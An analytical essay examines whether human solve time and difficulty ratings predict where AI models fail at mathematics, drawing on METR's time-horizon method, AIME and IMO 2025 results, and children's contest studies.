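# Why human solve time is a poor predictor of AI failure in mathematics

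## What solve time measures and how it is used to predict AI failure

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), publicly available AI models failed the problem people found easiest, though some solved harder ones.

To predict where AI systems will fail, researchers often time people on a set of tasks, run AI systems on the same tasks, and treat the human time as a measure of how hard each task is for a machine. If a system completes most ten-minute tasks but few ten-hour ones, they expect it to fail at a task that would take a person a month. The approach was developed in software engineering, where it works fairly well. How much we can conclude from knowing that a mathematics problem would take an expert three days depends on whether the approach also works in mathematics.

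### Solve time

Solve time is the working time a person with suitable training needs to solve a problem. Researchers either time people or use an estimate, which may be their own or an expert's.

Solve time depends heavily on what counts as "suitable training". The standard method comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, compared two groups of people on real repair jobs from METR's own code. Someone who maintained the code fixed one fault in 5 minutes, while a hired engineer who was new to it took 81. Across the jobs compared, the hired engineers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the AI results fitted the hired engineers' times better. In mathematics, there is probably a similar gap between a specialist who has seen the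 key lemma before and an equally able mathematician who has not.

Very short solve times also include a lot of time not spent solving the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people working and saw that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Solve time is easy to confuse with difficulty rating, solution length and the time a problem has stood open. A difficulty rating is a judgement of how hard a problem is for people, which experts make directly or derive from contest results. Two problems can have the same rating even if only a few people see the trick to one and solve it quickly, while the other takes everybody an afternoon. Length is the number of steps in a solution. A three-line proof may take a week to find, while a page of routine algebra is quick to write. The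 time a problem has stood open is calendar time, which includes the years when nobody was working on it.

Human solve time also differs from the time an AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time.

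### The mathematical tests

Most of the evidence on mathematics comes from a handful of contests and benchmarks. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), school students have three hours to answer 15 questions, each with a whole number as its answer. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading international contest for school students, has six problems that require full proofs, split over two sessions of 4.5 hours each. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach, rates olympiad problems on his Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), which runs from 0 to 60 in steps of 5. Harder problems get higher ratings, and few are rated above 50. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems in four tiers, from advanced undergraduate questions to short research projects.

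A contest's time limit covers the whole exam, so it doesn't give a solve time for each problem. For AIME-style questions, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* starts from the three-hour limit, assumes the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and then adjusts for how often a good contestant would succeed. The resulting times were not measured but estimated by someone who knows the contest well.

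Most systems that now take these tests are reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. This working is made up of reasoning tokens, each a word or part of a word, which researchers count as a measure of the model's effort. Some systems also produce computer-checked proofs, written in a formal language so that a program can verify every step.

### From solve times to a time horizon

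Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about 3 seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, takes about 8 hours.

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and paid bonuses for success and speed. It timed its own staff on the shortest tasks. It used over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and relied on its own estimates of solve time for 21 tasks.

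To get a single figure for each task, the team took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 2 hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Human times vary by multiples, with one person taking three or four times as long as another, and the geometric mean keeps the slowest person from dominating the result. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted AI success better than the ordinary mean did.

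Their decision to drop failed attempts is more debatable. People often failed for reasons that would not apply to a machine, such as boredom or a pay scheme that made it worth giving up early. But if half the people who try a task never finish it, the times of the other half make the task look quicker than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis accounting for the failures and got horizons 28–47% higher. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

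Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and the team reduced every attempt to a success or a failure. They then fitted a logistic curve to each system's results. This S-shaped curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The system's time horizon is the solve time at which its curve crosses 50%.

### The formula and the slope

The curve has this equation:

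p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the probability that the system succeeds, t is the task's solve time and h is the system's time horizon, in the same units as t. The term log₂(h/t) is the number of doublings from t to h. It is 2 for a task a quarter as long as the horizon, 0 for a task exactly as long, and −2 for a task four times as long. At t = h the exponential equals 1 and p is one half, which matches the definition of the horizon.

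The slope, β, determines how much the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall as solve time increases. Each doubling of solve time multiplies the odds by exp(−β). With β = 0.6, roughly the average on METR's software suite, this factor is 0.55, so the odds nearly halve. With β = 0.1, they drop by about a tenth.

Take a system with a horizon of 60 minutes. The formula gives these chances of success:

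| Solve time | β = 0.6 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 81% | 64% |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 62% | 55% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 38% | 45% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 27% | 40% |

All three columns describe a system with a one-hour horizon, but only the first would help anyone choose which tasks to give it. At β = 0.1, the system is almost as likely to complete a 4-hour task as a 15-minute one.

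The problem with a flat slope is even clearer at other success rates. With β = 0.6, the system succeeds 80% of the time on problems with a solve time of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues, who measured 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones. With β = 0.1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of a second and the 20% horizon is nearly 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. A horizon quoted without its slope can be close to meaningless, because a fitted curve will cross 50% somewhere even if solve time has little to do with success.

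Slopes from different papers cannot be compared directly if the papers use different logarithms. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses base 2, as above. The formula in METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions implies natural logarithms, and a base-2 slope of 0.6 is about 0.87 on that scale.

Even when success falls clearly as solve time rises, the curve describes an average over many tasks, so a system does not necessarily have an even chance on each task at its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian also found, across 26 AI systems, that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same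 result in 83% of cases, while the standard curve implied about 60%. So the outcome depends heavily on properties of the task, or on how well the task suits the system, that solve time doesn't measure.

### The assumption under test

This method assumes that human time strongly predicts difficulty for AI, and METR says the logistic model is valid only if this holds. When METR extended the method to other fields, including mathematics contests, it judged the link with human time too weak for a meaningful horizon if more than half the AI models on a benchmark had a slope below 0.25. This cut-off is lenient, because at a slope of 0.25 (the middle column of the table), making a task sixteen times as long, from 15 minutes to 4 hours, lowers the chance of success only from 62% to 38%.

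It is reasonable to expect AI to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, because longer tasks usually have more steps at which something can go wrong. Data from software tasks mostly support this. When Kwa and colleagues averaged results over all their AI models, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. Averaging raises this figure because it removes much of the scatter between individual tasks and systems.

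The relationship between solve time and difficulty is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 METR tasks and let the data determine the shape of the relationship, whereas the standard formula assumes a straight line. Time predicted difficulty well overall, but the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour software task was barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. They estimate that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AIME questions, which take 12 minutes on average, would fall within the flat range. Software results can't show whether mathematics has a flat range in the same place, but they do show that time can predict difficulty well overall and still predict very little within a particular range.

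### Why forecasters care

Time horizons became influential because they put AI progress on a scale that is easy to understand. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. Extrapolating this trend, they expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin disputes this in *Against the METR graph*, objecting that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

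These forecasts are sensitive to results on the longest tasks, where data are scarcest. In a January note for METR (2026) on the limits of the method, one of the paper's main authors pointed out that most of the longer tasks had no human timings, and that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. That setting governs how sharply horizon growth accelerates. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

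AI companies also sort their results by human time. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of coding agents on research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If the two groups are treated as one doubling apart, the slope was about 0.7 in March and a little under 0.5 in October. Time therefore still predicted failure, perhaps less sharply than before, though two groups of tasks are too few to establish a trend. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI's summary does not control for human time in that comparison, so some of the gap may come from longer jobs.

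Applied to mathematics, the extrapolation implies that a system still failing some ten-minute contest questions should be far from solving a problem that would take a specialist months.

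## How well human time and difficulty predict AI results on timed problems

The case for using human solve time to predict AI failure in mathematics could rest on evidence that AI models work longer on problems that take people longer, that they fail those problems more often, or that they fail more often on problems that experts rate as harder. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, but that claim is the least useful for predicting failure because a model can work longer on a problem and still solve it. Most of the apparent evidence that models fail more often on problems that take people longer uses difficulty ratings rather than solve times.

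### Solve time and model effort

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people, and counted the reasoning tokens the models wrote. They used tokens because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). The seven tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, who is tallest?), intuitive judgements about short stories, and ARC, puzzles that involve inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid.

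Within each task, problems that took people longer also tended to take the main model, DeepSeek-R1, more tokens. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on the task, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average as 0.57. With a correlation of that size, human time accounts for about a third of the variation in tokens from problem to problem.

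Across tasks the correlation was much higher, at 0.97, with arithmetic taking the least work and ARC the most for both people and models. But this compares only seven averages, and averaging removes most of the scatter. In Davidson's own experiment, 1,854 people and six reasoning models chose which of two social media posts more clearly broke a hate speech policy. The correlation between human time and model tokens was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when he grouped the same decisions by the kinds of slur in the two posts. So a correlation between averages can be very high even when human time poorly predicts how much work a model will do on a particular problem.

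Text length could also produce a match between human time and model tokens, since longer questions take longer to read and may draw longer answers. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which had people and models choose between possible explanations, item length correlated at 0.67 with human time. After the researchers removed the effect of length, the link between time and tokens was still clear for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), however, found no general correspondence between human response times on 50 items built from made-up words and the number of tokens that reasoning models used.

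The arithmetic results are the closest to mathematics, and they suggest that token counts rise with the work involved. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums, such as sums without and with carrying, or sums of two numbers and of three. Across two models and three effort settings, the models used more tokens on the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying clearly slowed people down when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same pattern.

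Three critiques of de Varda and colleagues appeared in the same journal, PNAS, in 2026. Yueqing Hu, who wrote one of them, later summarised all three in a paper with Wang. Dujmović argued that similar behaviour does not show similar mechanisms. Hu argued that the written working may help a model reach its answer without recording the computation behind it. Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting on GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote lengthy working for 2 + 2, which they suspected was a trained habit. De Varda and colleagues replied that the regularity they reported is worth explaining even if people and models don't share a mechanism and the working isn't a faithful record.

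Most of this dispute doesn't matter for predicting failure. Human difficulty can help forecast AI failure as long as models have trouble with the same problems as people, even if they think differently. The objection from Vankov and colleagues is more relevant, because if extra tokens barely change accuracy, a high token count is weak evidence that a problem is near the limit of the model's ability.

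Hu and Wang ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort to see whether the match with human time changed. The average correlation, on a transformed scale, hardly changed, at 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562. But the setting also hardly changed the amount of working, and on arithmetic the token counts were practically the same at low and high effort. Hu and Wang had said that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length of the working, yet they still conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. Earlier work by Hu and other colleagues supports that conclusion better. In that work, smaller models learned by imitating the written working of reasoning models. They still wrote long working, but their average correlation with human time fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

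### When more effort goes with failure

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reanalysed three of the tasks to relate effort to failure, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Each model attempted each puzzle only once in these data, so the model figure compares models that solved a puzzle with models that didn't, rather than successful and failed runs by the same model.

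The reversal did not appear on every task. The intuitive judgements showed the same directions, though the human effect there was small and uncertain. In separate analyses of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models. That estimate is unreliable because each model made only five to eight errors on the task.

Some of the human pattern probably comes from people giving up. Among failed attempts at ARC, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Treating the length of a failed human attempt as a solve time would make a puzzle that most people abandon look quick to solve. For models, long reasoning may be a stronger sign of failure than it is for people. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), which tests measures of effort on AIME 2025 and other problems, describes lower accuracy with longer reasoning as a frequent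 observation. But a token count is available only after the model has run, so it can't replace a prediction made in advance from human time.

Wang left arithmetic out because all the reasoning models made essentially no errors on it. So on the only mathematical tasks in the original study, human time predicted the models' effort well but could not predict their failures.

### Solve time and failure

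To see whether time also predicts failure, METR applied its time-horizon method in July 2025 to nine existing benchmarks, ranging from contest mathematics and science questions to web browsing and video. The main result was encouraging for the method, as the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in contest mathematics, science questions and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months.

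The slopes are a better test of how well human time predicts AI results than the horizons are. A set of questions about videos failed METR's rule that at least half the models must reach a slope of 0.25. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and still answered 67% correctly on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR used each video's length as the human time, but a person who can skip through a video may need much less.

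On Mock AIME, a practice version of the American mathematics contest, METR found that the slope relating human solve time to AI failure was about the same for weak and strong models, so time still seemed to predict failure in mathematics as models improved. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the slope weakened as models improved. Time seemed to predict failure strongly for GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, but only weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

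The study also included MATH, a large set of contest-style problems in five difficulty levels. METR had only overall scores for MATH, and a single percentage can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average from its software tasks. That slope already builds in a link between human solve time and AI failure, so the MATH horizon can't be evidence that the link exists.

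### Where the mathematics times came from

Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on MATH problems until he had at least four at each difficulty level, and got 24 of 28 right. He then fitted a distribution of times to each level and adjusted it for his success rate at that level. These are measurements, but they come from one person and a handful of problems per level.

METR estimated the AIME times by assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and spacing the times evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the times add up to the exam's three hours, they run from about 4.8 minutes for question 1 to 24 minutes for question 15.

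METR then adjusted these times for the chance that a strong contestant, who scores about 10 out of 15, would get each question right. It estimated this chance as 0.98 for question 1 and 0.10 for question 15. It describes the adjusted time as the total time people would spend if one person after another attempted the question until somebody succeeded. If each attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so the adjusted time is t/p. This matches METR's treatment of another benchmark, where people succeeded at 72.36% of the computer tasks and METR multiplied the times by 1/0.7236.

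| | Question 1 | Question 15 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed working time | 4.8 minutes | 24 minutes | 5 |
| Estimated chance of success | 0.98 | 0.10 | 9.8 |
| Adjusted time | 4.9 minutes | 238 minutes | 49 |

The adjustment widens the range from a factor of 5 to a factor of 49. The full range is 5.6 doublings, the unit that the slope uses, with 2.3 from the assumed working times and 3.3 from the success rates. So nearly 60% of the spread in "time" comes from differences in how often people fail.

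A reasonable argument for this adjustment is that if nine out of ten capable people fail a question, getting it solved takes more human time than a single attempt. But the result isn't a solve time in the ordinary sense, since the last question's adjusted time is almost four hours, longer than the whole exam. Without the adjustment, no AIME question would take more than 24 minutes, and any horizon of an hour or more on this test would be an extrapolation.

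Both ingredients also depend entirely on a question's position in the exam. The organisers put the questions in rough order of difficulty, and METR converted that order into minutes. On Mock AIME, METR therefore found that AI models fail late questions more often than early ones. That result is real, but it concerns difficulty order, and it would look much the same if every question took people exactly twelve minutes and fewer people solved the later ones.

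The size of the slope also depends on the conversion. If the same AI results are spread over 2.3 doublings instead of 5.6, the slope is about 2.4 times as steep. A benchmark could therefore fall above or below METR's 0.25 cut-off depending on an assumption about human times, even with identical model results.

METR had similar trouble with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. It assigned typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems, based on Kwa's memory of his own interview practice, and got a much steeper slope than on its software tasks. For the slopes to match, hard problems would need to take about 40 times as long as easy ones. METR thought this unlikely and suspected that the hard problems are harder in ways besides length.

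GPQA Diamond is a better test of whether human time itself predicts AI results, because its times come from two experts' annotations on each question. It is also the test where that relationship faded for the strongest models. METR cautions that the sample is small and the range of times is narrow.

### Difficulty ratings and failure

The AIME evidence may reflect difficulty, which ratings measure more directly. In 2025, Epoch AI compared difficulty ratings with AI results on that year's contests, combining two rating systems into one scale. Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for contests, rates whole contests and blocks of questions from 1 to 10. Evan Chen's MOHS ratings rate individual problems at the IMO and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

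| Rating | Problems | Best AI results, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME questions 1–13 | above 95% at each rating |
| 6 | AIME questions 14–15 | 69% |
| 7 | olympiad problems, MOHS 5–15 | all five tested publicly solved at least once |
| 8 | olympiad problems, MOHS 20–35 | all four solved, counting unreleased systems |
| 9 | olympiad problems, MOHS 40–50 | neither of two solved |

AI systems' success rate fell as the difficulty rating rose, which is the best evidence in mathematics that human judgements of difficulty predict AI failure. The problems ranged from ones most contestants can solve to ones almost none can.

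However, few of the problems had ratings at the top of the scale. To add more, Epoch AI gave the public version of Google's Deep Think two problems from the 2024 IMO, one rated 8 and one rated 9. It failed both in all ten attempts. A stronger, unreleased version had solved both of the problems rated 8 at the 2025 IMO. Even with the added problem, only three were rated 9, and Epoch AI's conclusion about that level assumes those three were typical. These results also date from 2025, so the ceiling at 9 may not be the limit of current systems.

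At the lower end, Epoch AI's difficulty ratings follow question order on the AIME, as METR's times do. The two analyses therefore support each other less than they seem to, because for much of their range both measure whether later AIME questions are harder for AI.

The relationship looks much weaker with a larger set of problems. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 35 language models on 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a dataset with human-oriented difficulty ratings on the Art of Problem Solving scale. When they averaged accuracy at each difficulty level, the rank correlation between level and accuracy was −0.52. A rank correlation compares only the order of the items, so −1 would mean that accuracy fell with every step up in difficulty. For individual problems, the correlation between the rating and the models' error rate was only 0.34.

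The correlation of −0.52 is surprisingly weak for one between averages, since averaging removed most of the scatter in Davidson's data and left correlations around 0.9. It means some higher-rated levels were easier for the models than lower-rated ones. Errors in the ratings could be part of the reason, since Li and colleagues describe methods in which language models assign ratings on this scale automatically. DeepMath is also deliberately hard, so it leaves out many of the easy problems that make the trend in Epoch AI's results so visible.

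Li and colleagues also reworded problems in ways they assumed would not change the difficulty for people. Accuracy still fell, from 80% to 69% on the easiest group and from 63% to 44% on the hardest. If their assumption is right, a person would give both versions of a problem the same difficulty rating, even though a model is noticeably more likely to fail on the reworded one.

Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2026) report a more specific exception in *Putnam-like dataset summary*. They wrote 96 new problems in the style of the Putnam, a contest for university students, with 16 at each of six levels of intended difficulty. They graded the full written solutions of six AI models from early 2025. Levels 5 and 6 were clearly harder for the models than the rest, as intended. But the models did better on level 4 than on level 3, and a one-sided test gave a probability of 0.02 for a difference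 this large arising by chance.

Bieganowski and colleagues suggest that models are good at long calculations and at recalling known results, and that people might rate problems requiring these as harder. That's plausible, but the mix of subjects may also have contributed. Eleven of the level 3 problems were in analysis, compared with seven at level 4. Analysis was one of the models' weaker subjects, and the graders suspected that models had lost marks there for unjustified numerical approximations even when their final answers were right. All six models attempted the same 16 problems at each level, so one or two unusual problems could affect all their scores.

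The human ordering may also be unreliable between adjacent levels. Bieganowski and colleagues report the same kind of irregularity in results from the real Putnam, and recommend grouping the six levels into easy, medium and hard pairs, which restores the expected order. Together, the studies suggest that ratings are useful for telling an easy contest question from a hard olympiad problem, but much less useful for comparing two problems one level apart.

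### How narrow ranges and saturation affect the correlation

Some of the disagreement between these studies arises because their tests cover different ranges of human solve time. METR's software tasks run from about a second to 16 hours, which is nearly 16 doublings. With a slope of 0.6, the logistic formula makes the odds of success on the shortest task more than ten thousand times the odds on the longest. The AIME, before METR's adjustment, spans only 2.3 doublings, so the same slope makes the odds differ by a factor of four.

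A difference of that size is hard to see on a 15-question exam. A model with a horizon of 11 minutes, in the middle of the range, should solve about 3.1 of the five shortest questions and 1.9 of the five longest, a gap of 1.2 questions. Chance alone would typically move that gap by about 1.5 questions in a single sitting, so the model could easily do equally well on both groups even though time affects its chances.

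Saturation causes a different problem. When a model solves nearly everything, there are few failures left to predict, and some of them have nothing to do with difficulty. The answer key may be wrong, for example, or the model may misread a question. Suppose that time affects a model's chances with a true slope of 0.6, but that the model also fails a random 3% of questions for unrelated reasons. The slope that a researcher would measure between the shortest and longest AIME questions then depends on how good the model is:

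| Horizon | Success at 4.8 minutes | Success at 24 minutes | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 65% | 33% | 0.58 |
| 10 hours | 96% | 91% | 0.30 |
| 20 hours | 96% | 94% | 0.22 |

Time has the same effect in all three rows, but by the last row the measured slope is below METR's cut-off because unrelated failures make up a large share of the total. Similar failures could explain the weakening slope on GPQA Diamond. METR listed errors in the answer labels as a possible reason for o3-mini's low slope and proposed further analysis to check.

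Alternatively, the correlation may really have disappeared. If training has removed most of the reasons that longer questions used to be harder for models, the remaining failures will have other causes. Whether the correlation is hidden or absent doesn't matter to somebody deciding whether to trust a model with a question of this kind, since human time no longer helps to predict failures in either case. The distinction matters a great deal to somebody extrapolating to problems that take weeks, because a hidden correlation could reappear on harder problems.

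More questions of the same kind would help to tell the two apart. QwQ-32B, the best of the 35 models that Li and colleagues tested, got 95% of the 2,000 problems right, which leaves 100 failures to analyse. The same success rate on the AIME would leave less than one failure per exam on average. A wider range of difficulty would help more, but contests supply very few problems that have measured human times and are hard enough for the best systems to fail.

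## Quick problems that AI systems fail

A single failure on a quick problem is weak evidence against using solve time to predict AI results. With a slope of 0.6, a system with a one-hour horizon would fail 23% of the problems that take people 15 minutes. Failures on quick problems count against the method if they are much more common than the curve predicts, or if systems fail quick problems more often than slow ones.

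### Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO

Evan Chen rated the first problem of the 2025 IMO 5 on MOHS, the lowest rating of that year's six problems. The problem concerns all points (a, b) where a and b are positive integers and a + b is at most n + 1, for a given integer n of at least 3. These points form a triangle with n points along each side. The solver must cover every point with n different lines. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the task is to find how many of the n lines can be sunny.

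The answer is 0, 1 or 3, whatever n is. The key observation is that when n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle's edge contains 3n − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. So n such lines cover at most 2n edge points, which is less than 3n − 3 when n is greater than 3.

A line along a side is never sunny. Deleting it and the points on it leaves n − 1 lines that cover a triangle with n − 1 points per side, and the number of sunny lines stays the same. Repeating this step reduces every case to n = 3, where three lines must cover six points. A contestant can check by hand that 0, 1 or 3 of those lines can be sunny, but not 2. Adding side lines back gives a solution for any larger n.

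No publicly available model solved problem 1 on MathArena, a platform that tests language models on new mathematics contests, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). But the best of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3, which Chen had rated 25. MathArena gave it four tries at each problem, and on each try the model wrote 32 solutions and chose one by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament.

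Unreleased systems did better. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved problems 1 to 5, and the IMO's coordinators gave it 35 of the 42 points (Google DeepMind, 2025), just enough for a gold medal. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems, and both systems failed problem 6, which Chen rated 50. Epoch AI argued that the medals showed little new ability, because the five solved problems were all rated 25 or below and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. It was more impressed by the gain in reliability, since each system had a single submission and left no logical gaps in its five proofs.

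### Did the models lack spatial intuition?

Chen's reference solution deletes the side line in one sentence, while the Google and OpenAI models took paragraphs of algebra to prove the same step. Epoch AI attributed this to weak spatial intuition. A person can see that removing one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape. On this reading, the models probably couldn't, so they needed extra reasoning to prove the step algebraically. Epoch AI had noticed a similar weakness in xAI's Grok 4.

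The long algebra is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the step can also be written briefly in symbols. If the deleted side is the line x = 1, replacing a with a − 1 turns the remaining points into the same triangle for n − 1. The models may have proved an easy step in unnecessary detail.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was sceptical of spatial explanations when Greg Burnham suggested one in an interview for Epoch AI. Litt pointed out that mathematicians think in very different ways and that some geometers cannot form mental images at all. He would treat a model like an individual mathematician, who is good at some problems and bad at others. Because there were only three or four capable models, he wouldn't read much into which problems they fail. He also thought the models' approaches differ much less than people's, which would explain why they tend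 to fail the same problems.

Litt also dislikes human solve time as a measure of difficulty. He said that professional mathematicians would take longer than top contestants on many IMO problems because they would explore more and feel less pressure. Problem 1 is "quick" in that its solution is short and an expert rated it easy, but it has no measured solve time.

AI systems no longer fail problem 1. As early as 2025, a professor at UCLA reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that had failed on MathArena, reached gold-medal performance without further training when he changed how he ran it. Litt later said that essentially every frontier model had reached gold on the last IMO. Gold in 2025 required 35 points, so a system that failed problem 6 had to solve problem 1 to reach it.

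### Picture problems for children

Children's contests provide stronger evidence, because models often did worse on problems for younger children than on those for older ones. The Mathematical Kangaroo is a multiple-choice contest that more than six million children enter each year. In the American version, they have 75 minutes for 24 or 30 questions, or about three minutes each.

Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children’s Mathematical Olympiads*, tested models on all 840 questions from the American contests of 2020 to 2024. GPT-4o got about 42% right in the tests for grades 1 and 2 and 50% in those for grades 11 and 12. Gemini Pro got 26% and 41% on the same tests. Children averaged 64%, and their scores showed no comparable rise from the youngest to the oldest.

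This trend could have come from the mix of questions. Fewer than 20% of the questions for grades 1 to 4 were text only, compared with about half of those for grades 11 and 12. A model that was bad at pictures but equally good at text questions from every grade would have seemed to improve with grade. *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues, 2025) found the same upward trend in Kangaroo tests from four countries and suggested this explanation. The best model it tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 76% of the questions without images right and 45% of those with images.

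A larger study, *M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026), separated the two effects. It collected 1,747 problems from the Catalan contests of 2007 to 2024, about half of them with figures. For 114 problems from 2024, it also included results from more than 68,000 contestants aged 10 to 18. The table gives the percentile each model would have reached among the contestants at a given level, with the problems in English. Levels run from 0 (easiest) to 7 (hardest).

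| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7 | 95.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4 | 86.0 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | 47.3 | 57.5 | 96.9 | 94.5 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 47.3 | 93.6 | 89.3 | 61.8 |

All four models had their lowest percentile ranks at level 0. But percentiles also depend on the other contestants, and the lower levels again had more pictures. The more important result is that when Torres-Camps and colleagues looked only at problems with figures, most models were still more accurate at higher levels, which a shortage of pictures there can't explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, showed this pattern most clearly.

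The team inspected the problems and found that the figure questions at low levels mainly test visual skills, such as seeing how shapes fit together. At higher levels, the text describes more of what the figure shows, and the hard part is abstract reasoning. A model trained on a lot of olympiad-style geometry can often do that reasoning without the picture. The children, by contrast, found problems with figures easier than text-only ones.

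On text-only problems, the models were generally less accurate at higher levels, as expected from how hard the problems are for humans. The reversal therefore seems to come from the pictures rather than from elementary mathematics being unusually hard for AI.

### Children's times compared with model results

Cherian and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons between measured solve times and AI success in mathematics. They split the problems into a slow half and a fast half, based on the average time that children taking the test remotely had spent on each, and correlated a problem's half with whether each model got it right. The correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.14 across three models and twelve grades. Even in the strongest case, the split accounted for only about 7% of the variation in a model's results.

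The direction of the relationship is unclear. Most of the correlations were negative, which Cherian and colleagues interpreted as models doing slightly better on problems that took children longer. But they also call the slow half of the problems "hard" and say that they correlated success with hardness, in which case a negative correlation would mean that models did worse on the slow problems. The second interpretation fits better with the results for grades 11 and 12, where the correlations with time were most negative and models also did somewhat better on problems that more children got right.

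The times probably cover a narrow range, and splitting them into two halves discards much of the information in them. Still, the comparison suggests that knowing whether a child needs two minutes or four would barely have helped predict which Kangaroo problems a 2024 model would fail.

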